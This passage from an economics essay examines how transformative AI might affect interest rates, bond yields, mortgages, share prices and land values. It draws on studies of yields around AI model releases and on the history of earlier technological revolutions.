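Without the race to accumulate capital, expected growth raises the 30-year rate but hardly affects the one-year rate, since the AI will probably not arrive within a year. The race raises both rates because owning capital gives people a chance at future AI income, and they will lend their money only if the interest makes up for missing that chance. The extra saving reduces what capital earns in production, but the interest rate on loans stays high.

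All households in the model start with the same wealth and save the same amount, so none becomes richer than the others. They would be better off if they could agree to save less.

The size of the effect is not realistic. Households in the model save about 80% of output at first, which Maresca calls extreme. He also assumes that growth jumps to 30% a year and that the total amount of AI labor is fixed. If firms could keep building machines, as in the models of the previous section, a household that arrived late could still buy some, and the race would matter less. The race would matter more if a few early owners could keep control of the best systems.

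### Bond yields around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how bond yields, the yearly returns that buyers of a bond lock in, respond to news about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The theory predicts that good news about AI would raise yields, but yields on US government bonds (Treasuries) fell after these releases. The average drop was more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and lasted at least six weeks.

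A drop of ten basis points raises the price of a ten-year zero-coupon bond by about 1%. Yields usually started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release, perhaps because some outside experts had early access. Yields on inflation-linked Treasuries also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the decline.

To check whether chance could explain the pattern, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. In the window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, a result this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the many bonds tested. In a window twice as long, the figure was 13%. A separate test that shifted the bond data in time gave weaker evidence, with figures of 8% and 15%.

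Andrews and Farboodi sorted releases by whether Metaculus forecasters afterward expected general AI earlier or later than before. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected it earlier, but did not change significantly around the other 13.

Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases, after which yields might have been expected to rise, were good news in other ways. On a separate Metaculus question about whether AI would reach human-level intelligence before 2040, the average probability rose slightly around both groups of releases.

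The finding does not depend on any single release, but it can lose statistical significance when certain groups of two or three are excluded. Neither the S&P 500 nor the chipmaker Nvidia's stock moved consistently around the releases.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that long-term yields rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The total effect of AI news on yields may therefore be smaller than Andrews and Farboodi found, because their sample includes only companies that keep their leading models closed.

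### Why good news might lower yields

In the simplest version of the theory, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or a world without scarcity. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with γ at 2, each release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme event by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. Rapid AI progress is unlikely to have made investors expect the economy to lose most of its normal growth. A smaller chance of an extreme event cannot be the only cause, because it would affect ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally, and ordinary bonds gained more at long maturities.

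Safe interest rates could fall even as growth rises if the people who buy safe bonds are not the people who gain from AI. Maresca models this in a second paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets, while people who depend on wages expect to become poorer and so want safe savings.

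The formula for r gives the same result if g is the growth of the bond buyers' own consumption. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and workers expect to consume 3% less each year, they will accept a real interest rate of −2%. The owners of AI would normally want to borrow at such a low rate, which would push it back up. Rates would stay low only if something limited the owners' borrowing, such as credit constraints or the riskiness of their own wealth. In Maresca's model, the risk premium on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%, so shares have a very high discount rate even though bonds have a low one. Maresca says his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities," according to Blockworks.

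This explanation would also fit Björkegren's results, because closed models might concentrate profits in a few companies, while open ones might spread the gains more widely. However, Björkegren's data show only that the market reacts differently to open and closed models, and don't explain why.

Caballero's model of speculative growth gives a similar result because the gains go to wealthy households that save much of them. In Chen's hedging model, fear of an AI disaster can raise the prices of both bonds and shares.

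Faster growth could also make government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that tax revenue rises with the economy while much government spending does not. According to official US budget estimates, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Kung and colleagues estimate that 0.1 percentage points of extra growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, even after allowing for higher real interest rates.

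They warn that Congress might give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003. Their estimate also assumes the current tax system, which relies heavily on taxing wages, so it is more relevant to a modest productivity boom than to full automation. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US government default changed little around the releases, which is some evidence against this explanation. But investors could also worry that the government will let inflation erode its debts, which default insurance does not cover.

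PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* attributes about half of the drop in yields to a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for committing their money for many years. If that is right, part of the drop reflects greater demand for long-term safety rather than lower expected short-term rates. PIMCO earns its money by managing bonds, and its estimate depends on a statistical model because nobody can observe the term premium directly.

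Andrews and Farboodi conclude that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is correct. If bond buyers are mainly worried about their wages, households' long-term bonds could do well in a transition to full automation, but the standard theory implies that these bonds would lose most of their value.

### Long-term yields in 2026

Long-term yields rose in 2026 despite the pattern around AI releases. The 30-year Treasury yield rose from a low of 4.63% in late February to a high of 5.66% on October 5, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). By November 25 it had fallen to 5.23%, still 0.4 percentage points higher than at the start of the year. The rise between February and October would have cut the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by about a quarter and the price of an ordinary 30-year bond, which pays regular interest, by about 15%.

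Borrowing for AI contributed to the rise in yields. Technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt by early June, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). Analysts blamed this borrowing, inflation fears and changing expectations about the Federal Reserve for a sell-off in May that took 30-year yields to their highest level since 2007. A Reuters columnist also pointed to an oil shock linked to Iran. When yields reached another high in August, *30-Year Treasury Yield Hits Highest Level Since 2007* (Richmond, 2026) cited federal deficits as well as AI spending.

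A single AI release has a small effect compared with these forces. The 30-year yield rose by 0.22 percentage points in the week ending November 13, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026). It then fell by about as much over the eight trading days to November 25. Long-term yields kept falling at the end of the month even though the Federal Reserve was preparing to raise short-term rates, according to Tiarsmith's *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower* (2026).

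These yields include compensation for inflation, so they overstate the real interest rate. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on March 31, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but he thought it was still far too low for investors to be expecting explosive growth soon. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, a real rate of 2.75% corresponds to growth of 1.75% a year.

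Investors could still see a small chance of explosive growth. Suppose they see a 10% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 10% in ten years and a 90% chance that it will stay at 2% forever. With the same ρ and γ, $1 due in 30 years is worth about 9 cents if growth jumps and 41 cents if it does not. The probability-weighted average is 38 cents, a yield of 3.3%. That is only 0.3 percentage points more than if investors ruled out the jump. Even a 50% chance would raise the yield only to 4.7%. Real rates in 2026 are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth, but they cannot show whether investors consider it impossible or merely unlikely.

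### Bonds and cash

How much value a bond loses when interest rates rise depends mainly on how long its owner has to wait for the money. The table shows the effect on zero-coupon bonds that pay $100 after inflation if the real rate suddenly rises from 3% to 11% and stays there.

| Years until payment | Price at 3% | Price at 11% | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $97 | $90 | 7% |
| 5 | $86 | $59 | 31% |
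| 10 | $74 | $35 | 53% |
| 30 | $41 | $4 | 89% |

An owner who holds the 30-year bond to maturity still receives the full $100, which buys as much as before. But the bond's price today and its share of total wealth fall sharply. After 30 years of 10% growth, the economy is about 17 times as large, compared with less than twice as large at 2% growth. If the real rate fell to zero instead, as it nearly does in Maresca's second model, the bond's price would rise from $41 to $100.

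Inflation-linked bonds do not protect against this loss. They compensate the owner for rising consumer prices, but their market price still falls when real interest rates rise, as in the table. Ordinary bonds might even lose less if automation made goods cheaper. For example, if inflation went from 2% to −2% while the real rate rose from 3% to 11%, the yield on ordinary bonds would rise only from 5% to 9%. The price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond would then fall by about two thirds, and each dollar it paid would buy more than its owner had expected. If automation instead led to high inflation, for instance because governments printed money to replace lost tax revenue, inflation-linked bonds would do much better than ordinary ones.

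Deposits and money market funds, which hold very short-term loans, barely change in value when interest rates rise, and their owners soon earn the higher rate if banks pass it on. At a real return of 11% a year, $10,000 would grow to about $28,000 in today's money over ten years. Money in a checking account that pays no interest would get none of this growth. If real rates fell to zero, short-term savings would keep their purchasing power but earn nothing more, while people who already owned long-term bonds would still earn the old rate.

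Banks could suffer too, since many fund long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 when depositors rushed to withdraw their money after rising interest rates had reduced the value of the bank's bonds. Deposit insurance protects most households from such failures, but only up to a limit.

### Fixed-rate mortgages

When interest rates rise, borrowers with fixed-rate debt gain what their lenders lose. Suppose a family has just borrowed $240,000 for 30 years at a fixed rate of 6%, with monthly payments of $1,439. If real interest rates then rise by 8 percentage points and inflation stays the same, a new loan would carry a rate of 14%. Discounted at that rate, the family's remaining payments are worth about $121,000. The family has gained about $119,000, and whoever owns the loan has lost the same amount.

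The family benefits by continuing to pay 6% while its savings earn much more, or by paying less than the roughly $2,840 a month that a new borrower would pay for the same loan. It does not receive this gain in cash. Most US families have to repay the mortgage when they sell the house, which ends the benefit.

A family can also lose the gain if automation ends its wages. The payments stay at $1,439 a month, so a family with no income and few savings may have to sell or face foreclosure. Retired homeowners with secure incomes could keep a cheap loan more easily, but they tend to have smaller mortgages.

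Borrowers whose interest rate adjusts with the market would lose instead. With such a loan, the same family's payments would nearly double. Canadian borrowers usually fix their rate for five years or less, so most would face the higher rate long before paying off their loans. Countries that adopt AI slowly might have to pay higher interest without growing faster, because capital moves across borders. Silicon Continent's *r without g* describes this danger for European governments, and it would apply to European mortgage borrowers too.

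If interest rates rose, fixed-rate borrowers in the United States would gain by keeping their existing loans. If rates fell, they could usually refinance, which means paying off the old loan with a cheaper one, as long as they still had enough income to qualify. Lenders charge for this option by setting a higher interest rate when they make the loan.

American households owe slightly more in mortgages than they hold directly in bonds, and they also own many of those mortgages indirectly, through bond funds, pension funds and bank shares. A rise in interest rates would therefore mostly move wealth from some households to others. A family with both a fixed-rate mortgage and a bond fund would gain on the mortgage and lose on the fund.

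## What earlier technological revolutions did to asset returns

Machines have replaced large amounts of human work several times since the 18th century. The returns on shares, bonds, land and houses in those periods are the closest available test of the models described so far, although the economy still needed workers each time.

### Average returns since 1870

*The Rate of Return on Everything, 1870–2015* (Jordà, Knoll and colleagues, 2017) gives yearly total returns, which include both income and price changes, on shares, housing, government bonds and short-term government bills in 16 advanced economies. No earlier dataset of this kind included housing, the largest part of household wealth. The table shows average returns after inflation across all countries and years.

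| Asset | Average yearly return, 1870–2015 | Standard deviation | Average yearly return since 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 6.9% | 22% | 8.3% |
| Housing | 7.1% | 10% | 7.4% |
| Government bonds | 2.5% | 11% | 2.8% |
| Bills | 1.0% | 6% | 0.9% |

Simple averages overstate the returns on volatile assets. An investment that gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has an average return of zero, but its owner has lost a quarter of the money. With compounding, shares returned about 4.7% a year and housing about 6.6%. At those rates, $100 would grow to roughly $400 in shares and $680 in housing over 30 years. The United States was an exception because shares there returned more than housing, with averages of about 8% and 6%.

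Most of the return on housing came from rent, including the rent that homeowners save. Rents and upkeep are hard to measure so far back, and other evidence suggests the housing figures are too high. In *The Rate of Return on Real Estate* (2021), Chambers, Spaenjers and Steiner used the account books of four Oxford and Cambridge colleges to calculate that, from 1901 to 1983, the colleges earned about 2.3% a year on residential property and 4.5% on farmland after costs and inflation. National averages also leave out the risk of owning a single house, which can lose value while the market rises.

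### The British Industrial Revolution

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the same period, the annual rate of profit on capital, before depreciation, rose from about 10% to more than 20%. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

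Allen explains both phases with a model in which capital and labor were strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2 in 1810. Each new factory job required a fairly fixed amount of equipment, housing and city infrastructure. The steps are as follows:

1. New technology made each worker more productive, which had the same effect on production as adding workers.
2. Capital did not grow as fast, so it became scarce relative to this larger effective workforce. Profits rose and wages stagnated.
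3. Landlords and capitalists did all the saving. Capitalists invested about 20% of their income and landlords about 14%, so higher profits paid for more investment.
4. By the middle of the century, capital had caught up with technology, and further productivity growth raised wages.

At such a low elasticity, a small shortage of capital greatly increases capital's share of income. In the production function described earlier, an elasticity of 0.2 gives a ρ of −4. If capital per effective worker falls by 15%, the ratio of capital income to labor income almost doubles. If capital initially received one third of their combined income, its share would rise to about 49%.

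Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that workers' living standards rose slowly but disputes that workers lost much of their share of income. He objects to the prices used to adjust wages for inflation. What a wage can buy depends on the cost of food, rent and clothing, but labor's share of income depends on how wages compare with the value of everything the country produces, including exports. The price of British exports such as cotton cloth was falling quickly, so wages rose faster relative to output prices than to the cost of living.

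Crafts calculates the labor share by multiplying its 1800 level by the growth of wages, measured in output prices, and dividing by the growth of output per worker. By 1850, these wages were 65% higher than in 1780 and output per worker was 54% higher, so labor's share of income had risen by about 7% of its original level.

| Estimate | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share, 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
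| Labor share, 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% |
| Profit share, late 18th century | about 20% | 17.2% |
| Profit share, mid-19th century | over 40% | 31.3% |
| Yearly profit rate, mid-19th century | over 20% | 16.9% |

Crafts finds a shorter, shallower Engels' pause in the late 18th century. Clark, in *The Macroeconomic Aggregates for England, 1209-2008*, goes further, concluding that real wages grew faster than output per person during the Industrial Revolution. Allen finds Clark's wage and output figures unconvincing, and Crafts also prefers the less optimistic wage data. Crafts has the better argument about the labor share, because he could use price data that did not exist when Allen wrote. Crafts and Allen agree that profits took a much larger share of income in 1860 than in 1770. They mainly disagree about whether that gain came from workers or only from landowners.

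According to Allen, real rents per acre rose slowly from 1770 until the late 19th century, even as land's share of national income fell from about 22% in 1770 to 10% in 1860. Clark (2002), in *Land rental values and the agrarian economy*, estimated farm rents in England and Wales from records of charity-owned land. He found that income shifted rapidly from wage earners to landowners around 1800, when war and population growth had made food expensive, and shifted back toward wage earners after 1870.

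The falling importance of land may itself have caused much of the growth. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) estimate that English productivity grew by 3% per decade between 1600 and 1760 and 6% per decade between 1770 and 1860. They attribute much of the faster growth in output to land's smaller role in production. When most people farm, a growing population has to share the same fields. Factories and mines need far less land per worker, so each extra worker adds more to output.

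Few households could invest in the new industries. Before 1860, most profits went to the owners of unincorporated firms and partly paid them for running the business. Savers could buy British government bonds, which paid a fixed amount forever. Bonds with a face value of £100 sold for less than £50 in the war years of 1797 and 1798 and for about £100 in 1844. More of that gain came from peace than from industry, since the same bonds had sold for more than £90 before the war.

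Interest rates did not rise along with profits, although standard growth theory predicts that they would. Allen warns that this is weak evidence against the theory, because the law limited what lenders could charge. One London bank rationed its loans instead of raising its rates.

### Railways

Railways let many more savers invest in a new technology, through shares traded on stock exchanges. British railway shares roughly doubled in price between early 1843 and August 1845, then lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. Buyers had paid only part of the price up front, and the companies demanded the rest as construction went on, even while the shares were falling.

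The railways worked, and traffic kept growing after the crash. But Parliament had authorized hundreds of new lines, many of which competed for the same passengers and freight. Railways are reproducible capital, meaning that more can be built, and the added track reduced what each mile could earn. By the mid-1890s, companies with about a quarter of US track had gone into receivership, a form of bankruptcy.

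People who owned land near railroads often did better than investors in the railroads themselves. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (2016), Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated how much railroads lowered the cost of reaching markets from each American county, and how farmland prices responded. They calculated that without railroads, American farmland would have been worth 60% less in 1890.

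British landowners lost from the same change. Railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe, which according to Allen depressed British farming and rents in the late 19th century. Although the supply of English farmland was fixed, distant land could now supply food to the same customers.

Shareholders in a declining industry can still earn good returns. Railroads made up 63% of the value of the American stock market in 1900 and less than 1% by the early 21st century. Yet Dimson, Marsh and Staunton report in Credit Suisse's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2015* that American railroad shares outperformed the market after 1900. Much of the fall in railroads' share of the market came from new companies listing in other industries. Investors who expected little growth had also paid low prices relative to dividends.

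### Why new-technology shares rise and then fall

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi offer an explanation for such booms and crashes without assuming that investors are irrational. At first, nobody knows how productive a new technology will be. This uncertainty raises the price of firms that use it, because a very good outcome would add more to a firm's value than a bad one would subtract.

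Suppose a firm will pay $1 next year and investors discount its income at 8%. If they know the income will grow by 3% a year forever, the firm is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 0% or 6%, the firm is worth either $12.50 or $50, an average of $31.25. Expected growth is 3% in both cases, but uncertainty raises the price by more than half.

While the technology is used on a small scale, its failure would hurt only a few firms, and investors can spread that risk by owning many others. If it succeeds and spreads through the economy, a later failure would make almost everyone poorer, so investors demand a higher risk premium. In the example, if the discount rate rises from 8% to 10%, the two possible values become $10 and $25, and the average drops to $17.50. The price falls by 44% without any bad news about the technology. Other firms' shares also fall in the model, but by less.

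These price patterns look like bubbles only in hindsight. Investors in the model do not know in advance whether a technology will spread, so they cannot predict the crash and profit by selling before it. Historians study railways and the internet because those technologies succeeded, and leave out many that never became large enough to cause a boom.

Pástor and Veronesi found support for the model in American railroad shares from 1830 to 1861 and in technology shares from 1992 to 2005. The evidence does not rule out fraud or excessive optimism, which were also common in both periods. But it means that AI shares could crash because the technology had become important, so a crash would not by itself show that the technology had failed.

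### Electrification and the 1920s

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and nearly four fifths by 1929. Productivity gains came late because factories built around a central steam engine had to change their layout before individual motors were of much use. In the 1920s, output per hour in American manufacturing grew roughly 5% a year, according to John Kendrick's estimates.

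The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, rose about sixfold between August 1921 and September 1929. It then fell 89% by July 1932. Consumer prices fell by about a fifth, so the loss in purchasing power was around 86%. The index did not return to its 1929 level until November 1954, although shareholders who reinvested their dividends recovered much sooner.

Some of the companies closest to the new technology did worse than the market. The Radio Corporation of America lost about 98% of its market value between 1929 and 1932. Middle West Utilities, which controlled a large group of electricity companies, collapsed in 1932 because of its debts, even though households and factories kept buying electricity. Holders of US government bonds still received all their interest, and each dollar of it bought more as prices fell.

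Tight monetary policy, bank failures and falling trade contributed far more to the Great Depression than electrification did, so the episode is poor evidence of how electrification alone affects share prices. But it shows that a household can be right about a technology and still lose most of its money, especially if it has to sell during the crash. Millions of American workers lost their wages in the years when shares were cheapest, and many savers therefore could not wait for prices to recover.

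### Farmland and tractors

American farming is one of the clearest cases of machines replacing workers who used an asset in fixed supply, in this case land. Farmers owned about 1,000 tractors in 1910 and more than 1.5 million in 1940. If machines always enriched landowners, farmland should have become more expensive over those decades. The table shows the US Department of Agriculture's estimates of the average value of an acre of farmland, including buildings. The last column is approximate because early inflation data are imprecise.

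| Year | Price per acre | Price in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | $40 | $1,350 |
| 1920 | $69 | $1,100 |
| 1940 | $32 | $750 |
| 1970 | $196 | $1,600 |
| 1981 | $819 | $2,900 |
| 1987 | $599 | $1,700 |
| 2025 | $4,350 | $4,350 |

American farmland lost almost half its value after inflation between 1910 and 1940. Crop prices collapsed after the First World War and again in the Depression, and tractors also made land less scarce. Around 1915, American farms and cities used about 25 million horses and mules, whose feed took up roughly a quarter of the harvested cropland. As tractors and trucks replaced the animals, farmers could use that land to grow food for people.

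Between 1940 and 1970, the number of people working on American farms fell by more than half, and the real price of farmland doubled. Government support for crop prices added to the gain, because buyers paid more for land that came with a secure income. This period fits the theory of full automation better because, with fewer workers to pay, farms had more revenue left for the owners of land and machines.

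Interest rates were the main influence on farmland prices over the next two decades. Real rates were low or negative in the 1970s, and land buyers borrowed heavily. After the Federal Reserve raised rates sharply to stop inflation, farmland lost about 40% of its real value between 1981 and 1987, and many indebted farmers went bankrupt.

From 1910 to 2025, the real price of farmland rose by about 1% a year. Owners also earned rent, or avoided paying it by farming the land themselves. But the American economy grew more than thirtyfold while the price of an acre only tripled, so farmland became a much smaller part of national wealth.

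### Information technology since the 1970s

Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor, a complete processor on a single chip, in 1971. American share prices fell by almost half between January 1973 and October 1974, and stayed low for most of a decade. Greenwood and Jovanovic argue in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (1999) that the new technology helped cause this fall. Their argument has three parts:

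1. Investors realized that information technology would make many existing firms' equipment and methods less valuable.
2. The firms that would benefit most were still private or did not yet exist, so investors could not buy their shares on the stock market.
3. The total value of the stock market therefore fell at first. It rose again in the 1980s and 1990s, when new firms listed their shares and some old ones adapted or sold themselves to better managers.

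The total value of the stock market is a poor measure of what shareholders earned because of displacement risk, the risk that new firms will take profits from existing ones. Suppose all listed companies are worth $100 billion, and investors learn that start-ups will take half of their future profits. The market falls to $50 billion. Ten years later, the old companies are still worth $50 billion, and the start-ups list at a value of $150 billion, which brings the market to $200 billion. Someone who owned the whole market from the beginning has still lost half, before dividends, because owning the old companies did not give them shares in the new ones.

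In a follow-up paper in 2001, Hobijn and Jovanovic report that the American stock market was worth slightly more than a year's national output in 1972 but 45% of it by 1974. By the time they wrote, the ratio had risen above 200%. They found that shares had fallen most in industries that later invested heavily in information technology. The usual explanation for the fall, the sharp rise in oil prices in late 1973, does not easily account for this pattern. Inflation and recession must also have contributed to the fall, and investors in 1973 are unlikely to have foreseen the effects of computers in much detail.

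The boom of the 1990s ended in another crash, which hurt investors who had paid too much for the companies that built the internet, even though the internet itself succeeded. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, peaked in March 2000, fell 78% by October 2002, and did not regain its old level until 2015. Cisco, which made much of the equipment for the internet, did not return to its peak share price until December 2025, although internet traffic had grown enormously.

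In Greenwood and Jovanovic's model, existing companies lose value when investors first learn about a new technology, whereas in Pástor and Veronesi's, the whole market falls when the technology spreads. Information technology fits both models because share prices crashed at each stage, but two crashes in 30 years could also have unrelated causes.

Government bonds did well for much of the computer age. The yield on ten-year US Treasuries fell from almost 16% in 1981 to about 0.5% in 2020, which raised the price of existing bonds. Falling inflation explains most of the early decline. Computers may have raised productivity growth for a few years around 2000, but evidently not enough to keep real interest rates high.

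### Income that moved from workers to shareholders

The share of American business output that went to workers fell from about 64% around 2000 to about 57% in the early 2010s. *How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2025) estimates how much such changes contributed to the rise in American share values. It uses a model and historical data to separate the effects of economic growth, the division of income between shareholders and others, interest rates, and the extra return investors demand for taking risk.

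Between 1989 and 2017, the value of corporate shares per person rose by 7.2% a year after inflation. The last column below shows how much of that rate came from each cause.

| Cause | Share of the rise | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Income moved to shareholders, mainly from workers | 40% | 2.9 |
| Economic growth | 25% | 1.8 |
| Lower price of risk | 21% | 1.5 |
| Lower interest rates | 14% | 1.0 |

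At 7.2% a year, share values rose about sevenfold over the 28 years. Without the income that moved to shareholders, they would have risen only about threefold. Between 1952 and 1988, share values had grown a third as much, and economic growth accounted for essentially all of that increase.

A small change in labor's share can have a large effect on stock prices because profits are much smaller than wages. Suppose a company with $100 of revenue pays $60 in wages and keeps $10 in profit. If $5 moves from wages to profits, workers lose about 8% of their pay, but profits rise by half. If investors expect the change to last, the company's stock price should also rise by half.

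This is the best historical evidence that shares can partly insure workers against automation. However, Greenwald and colleagues measure the transfer without identifying its cause. Weaker unions, foreign competition, lower taxes and greater market power could all have moved income to shareholders. Greater market power would also protect profits, which automation alone might not do.

Most workers owned too little stock for the insurance to help them much. *Capital Share Risk in U.S. Asset Pricing* reports that when the capital share rises, the income shares of the top 5 to 10% of households by stock market wealth also rise, while the income share of the bottom 90% falls.

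Rognlie's *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) highlights housing's part in the capital share in the G7 economies. It subtracts the cost of replacing worn-out capital, because owners cannot spend that money without becoming poorer. This adjustment is especially important for computers and software, which firms must replace often.

Measured this way, the capital share has risen since 1948, but the entire increase came from housing. Housing's contribution grew from roughly 3% of income in 1950 to nearly 10%. The contribution of all other capital fell until the 1970s and then recovered, with little change overall. Much of the long-run gain therefore went to homeowners and landlords.

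Rognlie's results are compatible with those of Greenwald and colleagues, who start in 1989, when corporate profits had recovered only part of their earlier share. The starting date matters because both companies and housing gained at labor's expense if the comparison begins in the 1970s, but only housing did if it begins just after the Second World War.

### House and land prices since 1870

*No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) presents yearly house prices for 14 advanced economies since 1870. Adjusted for inflation, prices stayed roughly constant until the middle of the 20th century, then rose strongly, though by amounts that varied widely between countries. Homeowners therefore gained little from price changes during the age of railways and electrification, even as the economy grew several times over.

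Knoll and colleagues separated house prices into the cost of constructing the building and the value of the land under it. Rising land prices explain about 80% of the increase in house prices since the Second World War, and construction costs explain the rest, as one would expect if builders can reproduce houses but not locations.

Land was also in fixed supply before 1950, so scarcity alone cannot explain why its price rose later. Railways, trams and cars probably held prices down before then by continually making new land usable for commuters. A worker who once had to live within walking distance of a factory could move ten miles away, so landowners near the center had less bargaining power. Later improvements in transport were smaller, while incomes kept rising and planning rules restricted construction in many cities.

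Full automation could lower or raise land values, as in this history. Cheap self-driving transport and construction might open up more land, and the end of commuting would reduce the value of living near offices. But machine owners, as they grow richer, might bid up the price of the few places where many people want to live.

### How far the comparison reaches

Workers remained necessary in all four technological revolutions, so British wages could recover once firms had built enough capital. Full automation could prevent such a recovery, so the past probably understates how much income could move from workers to owners. It is also a poor guide to how long any one group of owners would keep the gains, because investors could build new machines much faster than Victorian capitalists did.

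Output per British worker grew by only about 1% a year between 1830 and 1900, so the period cannot show how interest rates would respond to much faster growth.

Records of past returns also overrepresent markets that survived. Jordà and colleagues studied countries that are rich today. Their data include Germany's and Japan's heavy losses in the Second World War, but not Russia, where the 1917 revolution wiped out private shareholders and bondholders, or China, where the Communists took over private companies after 1949. In *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (1999), Jorion and Goetzmann examined 39 markets between 1921 and 1996, including some that had closed for years. American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%.

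The same bias affects how people judge individual companies, since they remember the winners. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), Bessembinder examined about 26,000 American shares that traded between 1926 and 2016. Most earned less over their lifetime than short-term government bills. The best 4% of companies accounted for all of the stock market's gains beyond the return on bills, so an investor who picked a few shares would probably have missed most of these companies.

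## Index funds and listed shares

An index fund owns shares in every company on a list, usually in proportion to market value, so its owner avoids the risk of missing the few companies that earn most of the market's gains. The best-known list, the S&P 500, covers about 500 large American companies. If one company's share price doubles, its weight in the fund grows automatically.

### What an index fund misses

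A stock index excludes companies that have not gone public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public on November 19, 2026, according to Carbonaro's *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners* (2026). Before then, people with American index funds had only a small indirect stake in it, through Amazon and Alphabet. An index fund that adds a newly listed company pays the market price, so the earlier gains go to founders, employees and early investors.

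An index fund also excludes companies that do not yet exist. Its owner loses income to these companies before being able to buy their shares, as in Greenwood and Jovanovic's account of the 1970s.

Listed companies also issue new shares, many of them to employees as pay. If a company increases its number of shares by 2% a year in this way, the fraction of the company owned by someone who keeps the same number of shares will fall to 55% of its original size after 30 years. New shares sold at a fair price harm existing owners less, because the company receives money to invest. When a company buys back its own shares, the remaining owners' fractions grow.

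For an index fund owner, the g in the price formula is therefore the growth of payments per share, which can be much lower than the growth of total profits. Suppose total profits grow by 10% a year, but new companies and new shares take 4% of the market each year. Payments to someone who already owned the whole market then grow by about 5.6% a year. After 20 years, this owner's income has roughly tripled, while total profits are 6.7 times as large.

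### Profits after companies stop paying wages

Suppose a company has $100 of revenue, pays $60 in wages and keeps $10 in profit. It then replaces its workers with machines that cost $20 a year, and still sells the same number of goods.

| | Before automation | Just after | After rivals automate too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $100 | $60 |
| Wages | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| Machines | $0 | $20 | $20 |
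| Other costs | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Profit | $10 | $50 | $10 |

Profit rises fivefold at first. But rivals can buy the same machines, and each can win customers by charging a little less. Prices fall until profit is back at $10, and customers get the entire $40 saving. Shareholders still gain if prices fall by 40% across the economy, since their $10 then buys 67% more. Some companies would do worse than this example suggests because their customers live on wages and would have less to spend.

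If computing power is scarce, its owners can keep the saving instead. The company in the example would pay up to $60 for machines that replace $60 of wages, so the owners of a limited supply could charge nearly that much. Caballero (2026) derives a similar result in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, where each unit of AI capital earns exactly the wages of the labor it replaces while firms are still expanding their use of AI. A machine that does the work of two people earning $50,000 each would earn $100,000 a year. Once a shortage of data, electricity or other infrastructure stops this expansion, owners also collect a scarcity rent.

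In Caballero's model, every unit of capital receives an equal part of that rent. In reality, chipmakers, data-center operators, power companies and landowners would compete for it. An index fund would benefit only to the extent that listed companies owned whatever was scarce.

Companies could also keep high profits if rivals could not copy them. Faster invention could make patents lose their value sooner, as explained earlier, but network effects and regulation could still protect some companies. Network effects make a product more useful as more people use it. A new payment network with better software, for example, would still lack the shops and customers of the old one. AI assistants could weaken this advantage by making it easy to use many networks at once. Regulation can limit the number of competitors, for example through banking licenses or drug approvals, but governments that grant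 such protection can also withdraw it or cap prices.

### Displacement risk

Even if profits stay high, they may go to companies that today's shareholders don't own. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012) model this danger in *Displacement Risk and Asset Returns*:

1. New products arrive at an unpredictable rate. They raise total output but take customers from existing products.
2. Existing companies lose profits, and the skills of older workers lose value.
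3. Some of the new products belong to existing companies, and the rest belong to new founders. Today's investors cannot buy part of the founders' future wealth in advance, because the founders have not yet entered the market.
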